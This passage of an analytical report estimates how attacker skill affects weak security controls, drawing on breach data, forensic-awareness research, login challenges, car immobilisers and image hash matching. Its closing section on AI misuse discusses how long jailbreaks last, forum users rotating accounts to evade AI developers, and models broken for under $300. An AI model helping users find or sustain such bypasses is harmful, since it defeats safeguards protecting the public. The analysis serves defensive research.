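The two cases below estimate the mix of attempts from recorded breaches. Only the state-affiliated shares come from the breach data. The other values are judgements, chosen to give a wide but plausible range. An attempt is one adversary's effort to break into one organisation.

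| Assumption | Careless-heavy case | Skilled-heavy case |
|---|---|---|
| State-affiliated share of outsiders' breaches | 13% | 29% |
| Who commits state-affiliated breaches | Half skilled, half middling | All skilled |
| Who commits other breaches | 80% careless, 20% middling | 30% careless, 50% middling, 20% skilled |
| Chance that a skilled breach enters the record | Same as other breaches | One-third that of other breaches |
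| Success per attempt: careless, middling, skilled | 1%, 5%, 20% | 1%, 5%, 20% |

In the skilled-heavy case, the 29% of breaches with state affiliation all count as skilled. So do a fifth of the other 71%, which brings the skilled share of recorded breaches to 43%. Tripling the skilled breaches to allow for missing records raises it to 70%. Dividing each type's breaches by its success rate then gives the attempts. The results, after rounding, are:

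| Result | Careless | Middling | Skilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless-heavy case, all breaches | 70% | 24% | 7% |
| Careless-heavy case, attempts | 93% | 6% | 0.4% |
| Skilled-heavy case, all breaches | 11% | 19% | 70% |
| Skilled-heavy case, attempts | 61% | 20% | 19% |

Careless adversaries make most of the attempts in both cases, even where skilled ones commit most of the breaches. The mix of 90% careless, 9% middling and 1% skilled in the earlier worked example falls within this range.

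The result depends heavily on the success rates. If careless adversaries succeed in 5% of attempts, middling ones in 10% and skilled ones still in 20%, the careless share of attempts falls to 84% in the careless-heavy case and 30% in the skilled-heavy one. The skilled share becomes 2% and 45%, respectively. AI that supplies missing skill could narrow the gap between success rates like this.

Missing records matter less for the mix of attempts. With the original success rates, removing the correction for missing records from the skilled-heavy case raises the careless share only from 61% to 70%. An organisation that wants a narrower range would therefore gain more by studying the attempts its defences block than by finding another source of breach statistics. It should also replace the state-affiliated share with one suited to its own sector before using either case.

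## Estimating how often offenders slip from forensic case records

Breach reports contain little about how carefully intruders hid. Police files on violent crime contain more, because investigators and forensic laboratories record what offenders did to avoid identification. Criminologists call taking such precautions forensic awareness, and have studied it mainly in rapes and homicides. These crimes have little in common with hacking, but they show how people behave when a mistake could send them to prison for decades. If many offenders take no precautions even then, carelessness is probably not limited to people with little to lose.

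### How many offenders take precautions

Beauregard and Bouchard (2010), in *Cleaning Up Your Act*, examined 222 rapes by men imprisoned by Canadian courts. Beauregard, Chopin and Andresen (2022), in *Modus Operandi in Sexual Assaults of Female Strangers Does Not Change*, put the share of rapes involving any precaution at 55.9%, and note that men who were careful in one rape were not always careful in the next. The men put most of their effort into hiding who they were. They left semen at the scene in 63.5% of the rapes but tried to remove DNA in only a minority.

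A much larger French sample gives almost the same result. *Is There an "Expert" Stranger Rapist?* (Chopin, Paquette and Beauregard, 2021) used police data on 1,551 solved rapes by strangers. In 44.4% of them, the attacker took none of the precautions on the researchers' list. Nearly half of the attackers who took any precautions took only one, and 7.5% of all attackers removed or destroyed forensic evidence.

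Even these figures may overstate how careful the men were. The two most common items on the French list are silencing the victim and pressing her not to report the rape. An attacker might do either to control her, without thinking about the police.

Studies of homicide give a wider range of estimates. *The role of detection avoidance behaviour in solving Australian homicides* (McKinley and Ferguson, 2021) compared solved and unsolved killings in Victoria and summarised earlier research. *Rates and Features of Detection Avoidance in Intimate Partner Femicide in Australia* (McLachlan and Ferguson) looked at killings of women by their partners in Queensland.

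| Sample | Cases | Share with at least one known precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Rapes by imprisoned men, Canada | 222 | 56% |
| Solved rapes by strangers, France | 1,551 | 56% |
| Sexual homicides, solved and unsolved, Canada | 350 | 46% |
| Child homicides, United States | 347 | 53% |
| Killings of women by partners, Queensland | 100 | 43% |
| Solved homicides, Victoria | 35 | 71% |
| Unsolved homicides, Victoria | 116 | 71% |

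The samples are not strictly comparable, because researchers count different things. The Victorian study, for example, counts planning the killing as a precaution, which helps explain its high figures. But in every sample a substantial minority of offenders, and sometimes a majority, took no identifiable precaution.

More capable offenders take more care, but not consistently. *Expert Versus Novice* (Reale, Beauregard and Chopin, 2021) used a statistical method to sort 877 solved French cases of sexual assault combined with burglary or robbery into groups from novice to expert. In the burglary cases, 6% of the novice group destroyed or removed evidence, compared with 47% of the expert group. In the robbery cases, 2% and 17% did so. Some difference was to be expected, since destroying evidence was one of the behaviours that defined the groups. More surprisingly, even the most expert group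 skipped this precaution in more than half of cases of both types.

Beauregard and Bouchard found that offenders took fewer precautions when drunk or drugged, and more when they had selected a particular kind of victim or broken into a home. The same person may therefore be careless on one occasion and careful on another, so an attacker mix is better understood as a mix of attempts than of people.

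Wider knowledge of forensic methods does not seem to have made offenders much more careful. Beauregard and colleagues studied 2,489 rapes by strangers in France and found that the way offenders committed them stayed fairly stable from 2003 to 2017, despite advances in DNA analysis and the popularity of television dramas about it. Earlier work they cite found that the average number of precautions rose during the 1970s, peaked in the mid-1980s and then levelled off. This suggests people can know about a precaution for decades without bothering to take it. However, the French study left out offenders with more than one known victim, who had the most opportunity to learn.

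### Whether the precautions helped

*No body, no crime?* (Beauregard and Martineau, 2014) compared 250 solved sexual homicides with 100 unsolved ones in Canada. Precautions did not appear to improve an offender's chance of escaping detection, although some behaviour at the scene delayed the victim's discovery and therefore the arrest. *Rapists' behaviors to avoid police detection* (Chopin, Beauregard and colleagues, 2019) found that the characteristics of the crime best predicted whether police solved it, and that precautions could be counterproductive.

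Precautions may be more useful than this suggests, for two reasons. First, police learn much more about an offence once they have solved it, for example from a confession or a search. In the Victorian data, 68.6% of solved cases involved known destruction of evidence, compared with 12.9% of unsolved ones. If killers in both groups destroyed evidence equally often, investigators recognised it in only about one in five of the unsolved cases where it happened. That is quite possible, since successful destruction leaves little to find. McKinley and Ferguson accept that their figures for unsolved cases are probably too low for this reason.

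The gap between solved and unsolved cases is larger than their averages imply. They report an average of 1.71 known precautions in solved cases and 1.42 in unsolved ones, but the first average covers all 35 solved cases and the second covers only unsolved cases with at least one precaution. Among cases with at least one, their counts give averages of 2.4 for solved cases and 1.4 for unsolved ones. It is more likely that catching killers reveals more of their precautions than that taking more precautions gets them caught.

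The other reason is that offenders who take precautions may be the ones who need them most. A man who kills his wife is an obvious suspect, while a stranger may escape without covering his tracks. Research that McKinley and Ferguson review suggests that killers who knew their victims are the most likely to take precautions. Precautions could therefore help everyone who takes them and still appear useless when we compare solved cases with unsolved ones.

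Some precautions seem to make a large difference. Ferguson and Pooley (2019), in *Comparing Solved and Unsolved No-Body Homicides in Australia*, studied 55 killings in which nobody had found the victim's body. Police had solved 42.4% of them, compared with about 90% of all Australian homicides. The 42.4% figure may be too high, because it covers only cases that the authorities recognised as homicides. Ferguson and McKinley (2020), in *Detection avoidance and mis/unclassified, unsolved homicides in Australia*, argue that officials have recorded a "dark figure" of further killings as other kinds of death or as missing persons.

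Some offenders escape arrest without being careful. Balemba, Beauregard and Martineau, in *Getting Away with Murder*, analysed 350 sexual homicides and found that the unsolved ones fell into two groups. In one, the offenders were careful about evidence, while in the other, which the researchers call "lucky", the killings were sloppy and unplanned.

### Able operators who made simple mistakes

Violent crime statistics include few people with specialist skills in hiding. Ferguson (2019), in *Forensically aware offenders and homicide investigations*, studied 22 murderers with police training. They tended to take many precautions, but she could include only those who had been identified. Cybercrime has better-documented cases of technically able people who went to great lengths to stay anonymous and then made an elementary mistake.

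Ross Ulbricht ran Silk Road, an anonymous online market where sellers traded about $183 million worth of illegal drugs between 2011 and 2013. *United States of America v. Ulbricht* (2017), a decision of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, quotes an email in which he planned a shop "that couldn't be traced back to" him. For much of the next two years, investigators did not know who ran the site, and one of the two offices working on the case suspected two other men. But Ulbricht kept a journal about the business on his laptop, along with thousands of pages of chats with his staff, records of costs and profits, and the private key that identified him as the site's administrator. Agents arrested him in a public library while he was logged in.

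The laptop made the case against Ulbricht overwhelming, but it did not lead investigators to him. They had already collected significant evidence of his identity and taken over the accounts of staff who agreed to cooperate, so he might well have gone to prison even without the journal found on the laptop.

Alexandre Cazes founded AlphaBay, a later market of the same kind. The U.S. Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Alexandre Cazes* (2017), describes him as ultimately responsible for the site's operational security. He employed a security administrator, and the organisation used encryption and several layers of software to conceal its members' locations. But according to a separate court filing by prosecutors, early welcome emails from the site included his personal email address. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) records that Thai police arrested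 Cazes in July 2017 and that he died in custody a week later, apparently by suicide, so the prosecutors' account was never tested at trial.

In December 2013 a Harvard student emailed bomb threats to the university, hoping to avoid an exam. He used a disposable email address and Tor, a network that conceals where internet traffic comes from, but he reached Tor through the university's network after logging in with his student ID. The university's records showed that his was the only account using Tor when the threats went out, and the FBI identified him within days. His mistake is closer to a lack of skill than to a lapse of attention, because he chose suitable tools but didn't understand that using Tor on the university's network would expose him.

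State support does not prevent such mistakes. *Tracking the World's Dumbest Cyber Mercenaries* (Quintin and Galperin, 2025) describes Dark Caracal, a hacking group linked to Lebanon's General Directorate of General Security. The group left its control servers open to outsiders and registered some of its infrastructure under real names. Quintin and Galperin, who have followed the group for nearly a decade, traced its operators to a building in Beirut. They still describe it as surprisingly effective. Its mistakes exposed the group but did not stop it, presumably because no police force that could reach its members wanted to arrest them.

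### What records of captured offenders leave out

A long list of cases like these does not show that nearly everyone slips eventually, because it includes only people who got caught. It leaves out those who made no mistakes and those whose mistakes nobody noticed. The security writer known as the grugq (2025) makes this point in *Bad OPSEC Considered Harmful*, which criticises an online collection of failures in operational security (OPSEC), the practice of keeping one's activities hidden from an adversary.

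The official account of how an offender was caught may also be untrue. Investigators sometimes learn a suspect's identity from a source they cannot disclose, then look for other evidence they can present in court, a practice known as parallel construction. The evidence in an affidavit may be real even though investigators found it only after they knew where to look.

A suspect who left a personal email address in a public place counts towards the share of offenders who make mistakes, even if police used parallel construction to hide how they found it. But if a secret informer had already named the suspect, the mistake did not cause the capture, and assuming that it did would lead us to overrate slips as a form of protection. Published cases may exaggerate the role of slips because police can talk more freely about a suspect's blunder than about a confidential source.

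The grugq's own counter-example is "nachash", who ran Doxbin, a site where people published others' personal information. In November 2014 the FBI and Europol seized the servers of dozens of hidden sites, including Doxbin's. His attempt to hide the server had failed completely, and investigators had the machine and its logs. But the hosting account did not lead to a real person, and they never arrested him.

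This case shows that an operator can survive a serious failure, but not how often that happens. It also relies partly on nachash's own explanation of why he escaped, which may be no more reliable than a police account. He may have escaped only because he was a low priority. Still, a list of captured offenders would omit him, and nobody knows how many others it would omit.

### Setting limits with clearance rates

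The clearance rate, which is the share of recorded offences that police solve, limits how far the missing cases can change the result. Let c be the clearance rate and p the share of solved cases that turned on a slip. For the unsolved cases, "slip" has to include mistakes that could have exposed the offender but did not. If none of the uncaught offenders slipped, the share of all offenders who did is at its lowest. If all of them slipped, it is at its highest:

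lowest = c × p

highest = c × p + (1 − c)

Suppose police solve half of all cases, and the offender slipped in 80% of the solved ones. Caught offenders who slipped then make up 40% of all offenders. Anywhere from none to all of the uncaught half may also have slipped, so the true share of offenders who slip is between 40% and 90%.

The two limits always differ by 1 − c, the share of cases that remain unsolved. Studying solved cases more closely can therefore shift the range but not narrow it. In the table, p stays at 80% and only the clearance rate changes.

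| Clearance rate | Lowest share who slipped | Highest share who slipped |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 98% |
| 42%, as in Australian homicides with no body | 34% | 92% |
| 50% | 40% | 90% |
| 90%, as in Australian homicides overall | 72% | 82% |

Captured offenders are a reasonable guide to all offenders when police solve nearly every case. But if police solve only one case in ten, the solved cases could be full of blunders at almost any overall rate of slips. The same reasoning applies to failed terrorist plots and to slips by AI agents.

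The 80% is an assumption, and it would be hard to replace with a measurement. Sutmuller, den Hengst and colleagues (2020), in *Getting the Perpetrator Incorporated and Prioritized in Homicide Investigations*, found that studies consistently linked only one aspect of a case, the presence of eyewitnesses, to solving homicides. Results for DNA were mixed. Two people reading the same files could easily disagree about whether letting someone see the crime was an avoidable mistake. If one put p at 60% and the other at 90%, their combined range at a 50% clearance rate would run from 30% to 95%.

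Clearance rates also leave out unrecorded offences. If police solve half of the recorded cases but only half of all offences enter the records, the real clearance rate is 25%, and the range widens to 20–95%. This is a serious problem for rape, which victims often do not report, and for computer intrusions that victims never notice.

The lower limit is more useful than the range for calculating harm, because a slip that nobody notices prevents no harm. In the example, slips led to capture in 40% of cases, regardless of how many uncaught offenders also slipped. Even this 40% is not the share of crimes prevented, because the arrest normally comes after the crime. The gap between 40% and the true share of offenders who slipped shows how much more a defender could gain by noticing mistakes that now go unseen.

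### Narrowing the range

We can test values within the range by working out what each implies about the police. In the table, we again assume that police solve half of cases and that they solve 80% of those because the offender slipped.

| Share of all offenders who slipped | Chance of capture for those who slipped | Chance of capture for those who did not |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 100% | 17% |
| 60% | 67% | 25% |
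| 80% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 44% | 100% |

Any value above 80% would mean that people who slip are less likely to get caught than people who don't. That is hard to believe, so a reasonable range is 40% to 80%. At 80%, slips would not affect the chance of capture. This would fit Beauregard and Martineau's finding that precautions did not help, but that finding is weak support because police know so little about the precautions taken in unsolved cases.

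A value of 40% is also implausible, because it requires every slip to end in capture, and police often fail to use evidence that offenders leave. Beauregard and colleagues cite a survey in which 18% of unsolved American sexual assaults from 2002 to 2007 involved forensic evidence that police had never sent to a laboratory. They also report between 10,000 and 12,000 untested sexual assault kits in each of Los Angeles, Dallas and Detroit. If 18% of the uncaught offenders in the example had left evidence that could identify them, the lower limit would rise from 40% to 49%. The real increase could be smaller, since some untested samples would identify nobody, or larger, since other offenders made mistakes that left no sample.

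Testing old evidence would replace this guess with a measurement. Researchers in Cuyahoga County, Ohio, have done some of this testing on previously unprocessed kits from rapes between 1993 and 2009. *Research at Case Western Reserve University Sheds Light*, from Women in Academia Report, describes how the results linked individual men to very different assaults. To narrow the range, researchers would need to test a random sample of unsolved cases and count how many involved an avoidable mistake by the offender. Testing only the most promising cases would overstate the rate.

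Researchers could also study offenders who came to light for reasons unrelated to their own mistakes. When police seize a hosting company's servers or recruit an informer inside a criminal market, they may gain access to a whole group, both careful and careless. The 2014 operation that took down Doxbin reached dozens of sites. If researchers knew how many operators police tried to identify from the seized machines and how many they identified, they could estimate how often such people leave a usable trail. The estimate would miss sites that police never found, but it would include people like nachash, whom a list of arrests leaves out.

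## Measuring what weak controls stop, by type of attacker

Calculating a stop rate requires a count of failed attempts, which breach reports and police files mostly lack but the organisation that runs the control may have. Google has published some of the most useful figures, because it measured the same login checks against attackers who put in very different amounts of effort. The evidence on car immobilisers and on matching known child-abuse images is less direct, but it covers many years and gives some idea of how well a weak control keeps working over time.

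### Login challenges

The login-code figures that Thomas and Moscicki summarised come from a larger study. Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover*, examined the extra checks that Google imposes when a sign-in looks suspicious. They collected hijackers' attempts from February to May 2018 and sorted them by how the attacker worked:

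- **Bots:** 300,000 automated attempts, using leaked or guessed passwords
- **Phishing:** 50,867 checks shown to people who had collected passwords by deception, mostly in bulk
- **Targeted:** 453 checks shown to attackers who had gone after 214 particular accounts.

These groups correspond roughly to careless, middling and skilled adversaries. Many of the phishers were careless too. The researchers began with 400,000 accounts whose working passwords phishers had stolen, and only 20.4% of these had any new sign-in during the study. The phishers may have been waiting to use the passwords, or may have wanted them for another service.

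The table shows the share of checks that attackers failed to pass.

| Check | Bots | Phishing | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving a prompt on a phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Entering a code sent by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Entering a code sent to a backup email address | 100% | 92% | Too few cases |
| Naming the recovery email address | 73% | 68% | 79% |
| Naming the recovery phone number | 100% | 26% | 50% |
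| Naming the last sign-in location | 100% | 10% | Too few cases |

Some of these figures come from small samples. The margin of error for targeted attacks is 6 points for texted codes but 20 or more for the two questions about recovery details.

A check can stop every bot and still be nearly useless against phishing. Bots working from leaked passwords did not have people's phone numbers or locations, but a phisher who has tricked someone into giving a password can ask for these too. Security questions did much better, stopping 93% of phishing attempts, apparently because the victims could not remember their own answers. When phishers did answer a security question, they were wrong 78% of the time. But the real owners also struggle to answer, and only 37% of them passed in an experiment on familiar devices.

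The study had no comparison group of hijackers whom Google let in without a check. It counted an attempt as stopped if the attacker gave a wrong answer, skipped the check or gave up. Some bots may only have been testing whether a password worked, so the 100% figures probably overstate how well the checks would stop bots built to beat them. Google also shows each account the strongest check available, so accounts in different rows of the table may differ in more than the check they were shown.

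We can put these stop rates into the harm formula, using the attacker mix and harm values from the earlier worked example.

| Check | Attempts stopped | Harm removed if skilled attempts do 10 units | Harm removed if skilled attempts do 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone prompt | 99.8% | 99% | 91% |
| Texted code | 99.4% | 97% | 79% |
| Recovery phone number | 92.8% | 62% | 52% |

Prompts and texted codes stop almost the same share of attempts. But if skilled attackers do most of the damage, prompts prevent 12 percentage points more of the harm than texted codes do.

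These figures treat each check as a separate attempt, but targeted attackers often try again. They faced an average of 2.1 checks per account. Those who succeeded got in after one to nine checks, and the rest gave up after one to 12. If they have a 24% chance of getting past each texted code, independent of earlier tries, they succeed 42% of the time within two tries and 75% within five. With two tries per target, texted codes remove 64% of the harm in the more serious case, down from 79%.

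Even a weak check can sometimes be improved with little effort. Doerfler and colleagues cite an experiment in which half of the participants were tricked into handing over a texted code. When the text message included a better warning, only 8% were.

The checks also inconvenience honest users. Only 47.8% of sign-ins from unfamiliar devices that triggered a check succeeded in the same session, though 97.3% of users got in within a week, compared with 95.8% of people who needed only a password. The checks therefore seem to cause delays more often than lasting lockouts.

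### Engine immobilisers

An engine immobiliser is an electronic device that prevents a car from starting without its key. The European Union required one in every new car from October 1998, and *The Engine Immobilizer* (Van Ours and Vollaard, 2013) used this rule as a natural experiment. Whether a car had the device depended mainly on when it was built, not on how cautious its owner was. Studies of security measures that people choose for themselves lack this advantage. Van Ours and Vollaard knew of no study showing that burglar alarms, for example, reduce burglary on their own.

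They followed thefts of 24 car models in the Netherlands from 1995 to 2008, comparing cars built before and after the device became standard and adjusting for model, age and calendar year. They report that theft was 72% lower for cars with the device. However, this figure is a coefficient from an equation for the logarithm of the theft rate, and converting it properly gives a reduction of 51%:

1 − e^(−0.72) = 0.51

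The unadjusted rates support the lower figure. Thieves took 3.89 of every 1,000 cars a year without the device and 1.87 with it, a rate 52% lower.

Part of this gap arose because thieves moved to older cars. After the same conversion, theft of protected cars was 37% lower, and theft of the remaining unprotected cars 30% higher, than theft of unprotected cars before protected ones came on the market. The 30% figure is very uncertain, and the true increase could be close to zero. The published version of the paper, *The engine immobiliser* (2016), puts the overall reduction at 40% after allowing for displacement. It calculates that preventing one theft required fitting immobilisers to 34 cars at €50 each, or €1,700 in total. The working paper cites estimates of €5,000 to €12,000 for the social cost of a vehicle theft, so the device was worth installing even though most cars would never have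 been targeted.

The effect was much larger for cheap cars. The device cut theft by about half for city and economy cars, by 27% to 29% for compact and mid-size cars, and by 15% for executive cars, though the last estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect. Van Ours and Vollaard suggest that joyriders and people wanting a lift home tend to take cheap cars, while professionals want expensive ones to sell or break up for parts. This fits the idea that weak controls mainly stop careless offenders, but the researchers inferred the type of thief from the type of car, relying partly on anecdotes from police.

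British research could in principle test this more directly by comparing temporary theft, which is mostly joyriding, with permanent theft, where the owner never gets the car back. Van Ours and Vollaard say that a 2004 study by Rick Brown examined both and that its findings point the same way. But they argue that British studies cannot establish the size of the effect, because researchers lacked reliable data on which cars had immobilisers. In a 2006–07 survey, owners' answers implied that 46% of cars had one, but the true share was at least 70%.

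A safeguard that stops few professionals can still prevent a lot of harm. Executive cars in the Dutch data cost about five times as much as city cars, and thieves stole them about four times as often, so the expected loss per car was roughly 20 times as great. If the 15% estimate is right, an immobiliser saved about six times as much per executive car as per city car.

### Where blocked offenders go

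Immobilisers are an example of situational crime prevention, which tries to make crimes harder to commit instead of changing the people who commit them. Schneier (2016), in *Situational Awareness and Crime Prevention*, quotes the criminologist Ronald Clarke, a leading advocate of this approach, as saying it has had dozens of successes. A common objection is that displacement cancels the benefit.

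In the best-known review of the question, Guerette and Bowers (2009) examined evaluations of situational prevention for signs of displacement and of the opposite effect, in which a measure protects people it does not cover. Van Ours and Vollaard cite the review to support their view that displacement is often limited, and say their own finding of a clear overall benefit agrees with it. They explain that offenders get used to one kind of opportunity, and learning to exploit another takes time and effort.

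Their results also suggest that displacement depends on how many unprotected targets remain. Suppose protected and unprotected cars would otherwise have the same theft rate, and the device cuts theft of protected cars by 37% while theft of unprotected cars rises by 30%. If half of all cars have the device, about four-fifths of the prevented thefts are displaced to other cars. If 90% have it, about a tenth are. By 2010 nearly 90% of Dutch cars had an immobiliser, compared with about a third in the United States, where the law did not require one. The device may therefore have reduced total theft much less in the United States.

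This complicates Commey's assumption that opportunists have fewer alternatives than sophisticated adversaries. Professional thieves who wanted nearly new cars ran out of unprotected ones within a few years, but joyriders could keep taking old cars until owners scrapped them, which can take about 25 years.

Thieves could also have switched to a different kind of vehicle. Motorcycle theft in the Netherlands was already falling in 1995 and continued to fall, with no obvious surge. According to Webster's summary of a British report on vehicle theft, motorcycle thefts fell along with other crime until 1999 and then stayed fairly stable, while car thefts fell sharply. The report suggests that motorcycles were less well protected because thieves can carry them away. If motorcycle theft would otherwise have continued to fall, the stable number may include some thefts displaced from cars.

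Controls that offenders cannot see may also protect targets without them. Van Ours and Vollaard cite research on hidden car-tracking devices, which made it less profitable to steal even cars without them, because thieves could not tell which cars had them. Immobilisers may have had a similar effect. The last cars built without them had lower theft rates than earlier unprotected cars, perhaps because they looked the same as protected ones.

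### Matching known child-abuse images

Many online services compare uploaded pictures and videos with hashes (digital fingerprints) of abuse material that analysts have already identified. If a file matches, the company can remove it and report the user. This is a weak safeguard because it recognises only known material, and works only where a company uses it and can see what people send.

It still produces many reports. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects them in the United States, received 21.3 million reports of suspected child exploitation in 2025, nearly all from companies (*2025 CyberTipline Report*). They contained 61.8 million files, and about 62% of the images and videos were duplicates. Pictures of one child have appeared in reports more than 1.4 million times over 20 years. People evidently keep sharing files that companies can easily recognise.

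However, the total is a poor count of offenders. It includes other offences, such as attempts to lure children into sexual activity, and one person can generate many reports. More than 1.1 million reports came from Amazon's AI services, which had found suspected material in AI training data and supplied nothing that could help identify an offender.

The share of offenders that matching stops is also unknown, because nobody knows how many people share child sexual abuse images unnoticed. The reports do not separate careless users from skilled ones either. Changes in EU law allow a partial comparison. When privacy rules barred companies from scanning private messages in December 2020, reports concerning the EU fell by about 58%, according to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*. The British charity IWF says the fall took 18 weeks and notes that fewer reports do not mean less abuse.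 Likewise, a large number of reports does not show that matching has reduced abuse.

A temporary exemption later allowed scanning again, then lapsed from 3 April to 31 July 2026. German police had warned of a drastic fall in reports, but none followed, and they were still receiving more than 500 a day in June (Meister 2026, *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch*). This is weak evidence about the value of matching, because Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap kept scanning on other legal grounds.

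Only some reports lead to a police case. In the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), Denmark's figures show reports rising while investigations fell:

| Year | Reports received in Denmark | Cases opened | Cases per 100 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7,556 | 2,474 | 33 |
| 2023 | 9,938 | 2,278 | 23 |
| 2024 | 10,918 | 2,097 | 19 |

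One case can cover several reports, so the last column is not a success rate. Police may also lack the time to follow up. In 2023, Sweden ran a national operation to deal with reports that had not been prioritised, some dating back to 2018. Austria received 18,276 reports in 2024 and identified six children from them.

Many reports do not describe a crime in the country that receives them. Meister says that just over half of those sent to German police were criminally relevant. The matching technology may still be accurate. Google found that 0.54% of the files its matching system flagged in the EU in 2024 were not abuse material. Meta gives 0.12% for its own detection, but that counts only decisions it reversed after an appeal.

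Arrests are harder to link to the reports. The National Crime Agency's *Child sexual abuse is increasing in severity, complexity and accessibility*, published in February 2026, says the agency receives about 1,700 reports a week, and that each month British police arrest about 1,000 suspects and safeguard about 1,200 children. That is about one arrest for every seven reports, but some arrests will have come from undercover work, victims or other sources, and the agency does not say how many began with a match.

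Arrests also reach only a small part of the suspected population. When police were arresting 842 people a month, the National Crime Agency estimated that between 550,000 and 850,000 people in the UK posed a sexual threat to children. At that rate, police would arrest between 1.2% and 1.8% of them in a year. Millions of reports are therefore far from leading to the arrest of most offenders. These percentages are not a stop rate for matching, though, because many of the people not arrested may never have sent a known image through a service that scans.

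Even so, many offenders appear to remain on mainstream platforms. NSPCC's *We’re calling for tech companies to block child sexual abuse images* reports that UK police forces recorded almost 37,000 image offences in 2025. Police identified the platform in 10,811 of these. More than 40% of that group took place on Snapchat and almost a quarter on Meta's services. These shares may be too high, since police are more likely to learn about offences on platforms that report them.

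People who use encrypted services are more likely to avoid detection. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and recipient can read a message, so the company cannot check it on its servers. According to the European Commission, reports from chat, messaging and email services concerning the EU fell from about 1,015,000 in 2022 to 344,000 in 2024, while reports from social media and gaming platforms rose from 326,000 to 394,000. NCMEC attributes part of the overall fall to messaging services that adopted encryption and stopped scanning.

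### Why some weak controls last

The effectiveness of immobilisers stayed about the same for the first ten years after they became standard. Thieves then found an electronic bypass, but it took considerable preparation and technical knowledge, which would have put off occasional offenders in particular. Car thieves still rarely used such technology years after it became available. One explanation suggested in the British report that Webster summarises is that fewer people wanted to steal cars.

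A weak control seems to last longer when beating it takes fresh effort for each victim. An attacker who wants a texted code must get a new one for each account before it expires, whereas someone already running a fake login page can collect phone numbers with almost no extra effort. This would explain why questions about phone numbers stop bots but do so badly against phishing. Time limits can also add to the effort. Doerfler and colleagues note that texted codes may remain valid for hours or even days, compared with 30 to 60 seconds for codes from an app. They suggest this as one reason why attackers beat texted codes more often than prompts on a phone.

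A control also works better if attackers cannot easily avoid it. Google does not let someone who fails one check switch to a weaker one. The EU's immobiliser rule covered every new car, so thieves had fewer easy targets each year. Van Ours and Vollaard recognise that using the same device everywhere gives criminals a strong reason to work on defeating it, but for ten years this did not outweigh the advantage of wide coverage. Image matching has much patchier coverage. At the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing its list of 12.1 million hashes with only 78 companies, and five companies sent more than three-quarters of all the reports it received from online services that year.

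A weak control can fail quickly when the bypass becomes the default. Offenders who were too careless to look for an encrypted service gained the same protection when the service they already used adopted encryption. When the EU restored its exemption for voluntary scanning in July 2026, it excluded certain end-to-end encrypted messages, so companies cannot rely on the exemption to scan them.

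## What records of AI misuse show

AI developers rely on refusals, filters and account bans, which are weak safeguards because a capable person can often get around them. Measuring how often they stop people, as Google did for login checks, would require the developers' logs of refused requests, sorted by type of user. The public evidence is less direct and comes from criminals' conversations with one another, developers' reports on users they banned, and an image generator that was released with very few restrictions and had some added later.

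### What cybercriminals told one another

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, studied how people on cybercrime forums use AI. They searched a Cambridge collection of more than 100 million posts for AI-related words and kept the 97,895 threads begun between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 10 December 2025. They analysed 3,203 of these by hand. They drew 600 at random, some of them by topic, and used a language model to pick out the other 2,603 as being about writing code with AI.

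The search that found the 97,895 threads used common words such as "model" and "prompt", so the total is not a count of criminals using AI. The language model classed only 2.7% of the threads as about coding with AI, and about a fifth of those were irrelevant. Hughes and colleagues trusted the random samples more, because those samples revealed common uses of AI that the model's selection missed entirely.

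People who could already program gained the most from chatbots, which they used to look up errors and write routine code, often for their day jobs or hobbies. Beginners gained little, partly because they could not tell which part of AI-written code had failed or explain the fault to the chatbot. They could also more easily buy or get for free the ready-made scripts that most low-level cybercrime uses, which forum members share. Many newcomers also wanted to belong to a community of hackers, which a chatbot could not offer. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone on the forums using AI to discover a new software flaw.

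Most of the criminal AI use found on the forums did not involve hacking. Members filled websites with AI-written text to earn advertising money, ran social media bots, and used generated pictures and voices in romance scams. These schemes earned little per victim or page and had relied on automation long before chatbots. Most still needed a lot of human editing.

The study suggests that many attackers were low-skilled and gained little from AI, while a smaller number of more able attackers used it to save time. It doesn't estimate the proportion in each group, and it covers only forums that anyone can join, so it misses invitation-only groups and people who keep quiet. Hughes and colleagues argue that real gains would have produced a visible trade in AI crime tools or tutorials. That is a good argument about methods that many people could use, but a skilled group with a profitable method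 would have little reason to advertise it.

Some forum users try to hide from AI developers. Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows* describes a study of 163 threads on 21 forums from January to July 2025. Contributors believed the AI company could read their chat histories, and advised one another to keep identifying details out of prompts and to rotate accounts.

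Both studies predate the much more capable models of late 2026. Their findings about beginners apply to the chatbots of 2023 to 2025 and may no longer hold.

### How long jailbreaks last

Forum members reported some early success with jailbreaks, but from late 2024 they became frustrated because working jailbreaks were harder to find and usually lasted a week or only a few days. Some moved to open-weight models, where a jailbreak keeps working because the developer cannot change a file that someone has already downloaded, but those models were slower and generally much less useful. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards help even when people can get around them fairly easily, because the extra effort and cost prevent anyone from building a large, steady operation on a jailbroken model.

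A simple calculation shows why a short lifetime matters. Suppose a jailbreak works for L days, and a user then needs T days to find another. The share of the time that the user has access is

L / (L + T)

| Time needed to find another jailbreak | Access if each lasts 3 days | Access if each lasts 7 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 75% | 88% |
| 7 days | 30% | 50% |
| 30 days | 9% | 19% |

The jailbreak lifetimes roughly match the forum reports, but the times needed to find a new jailbreak are assumptions. A business that needs a model every day would struggle if it had access only 30% of the time. Someone who wants a single answer can wait for the next jailbreak, so the same safeguard may do little to stop them. A skilled user who finds a new jailbreak within a day loses little, whether they need the model daily or only once.

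How well safeguards hold up also depends on the model. The research organisation FAR.AI reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that it could break two leading models for under $300 each, while two others withstood every attack it ran.

### Users who got caught

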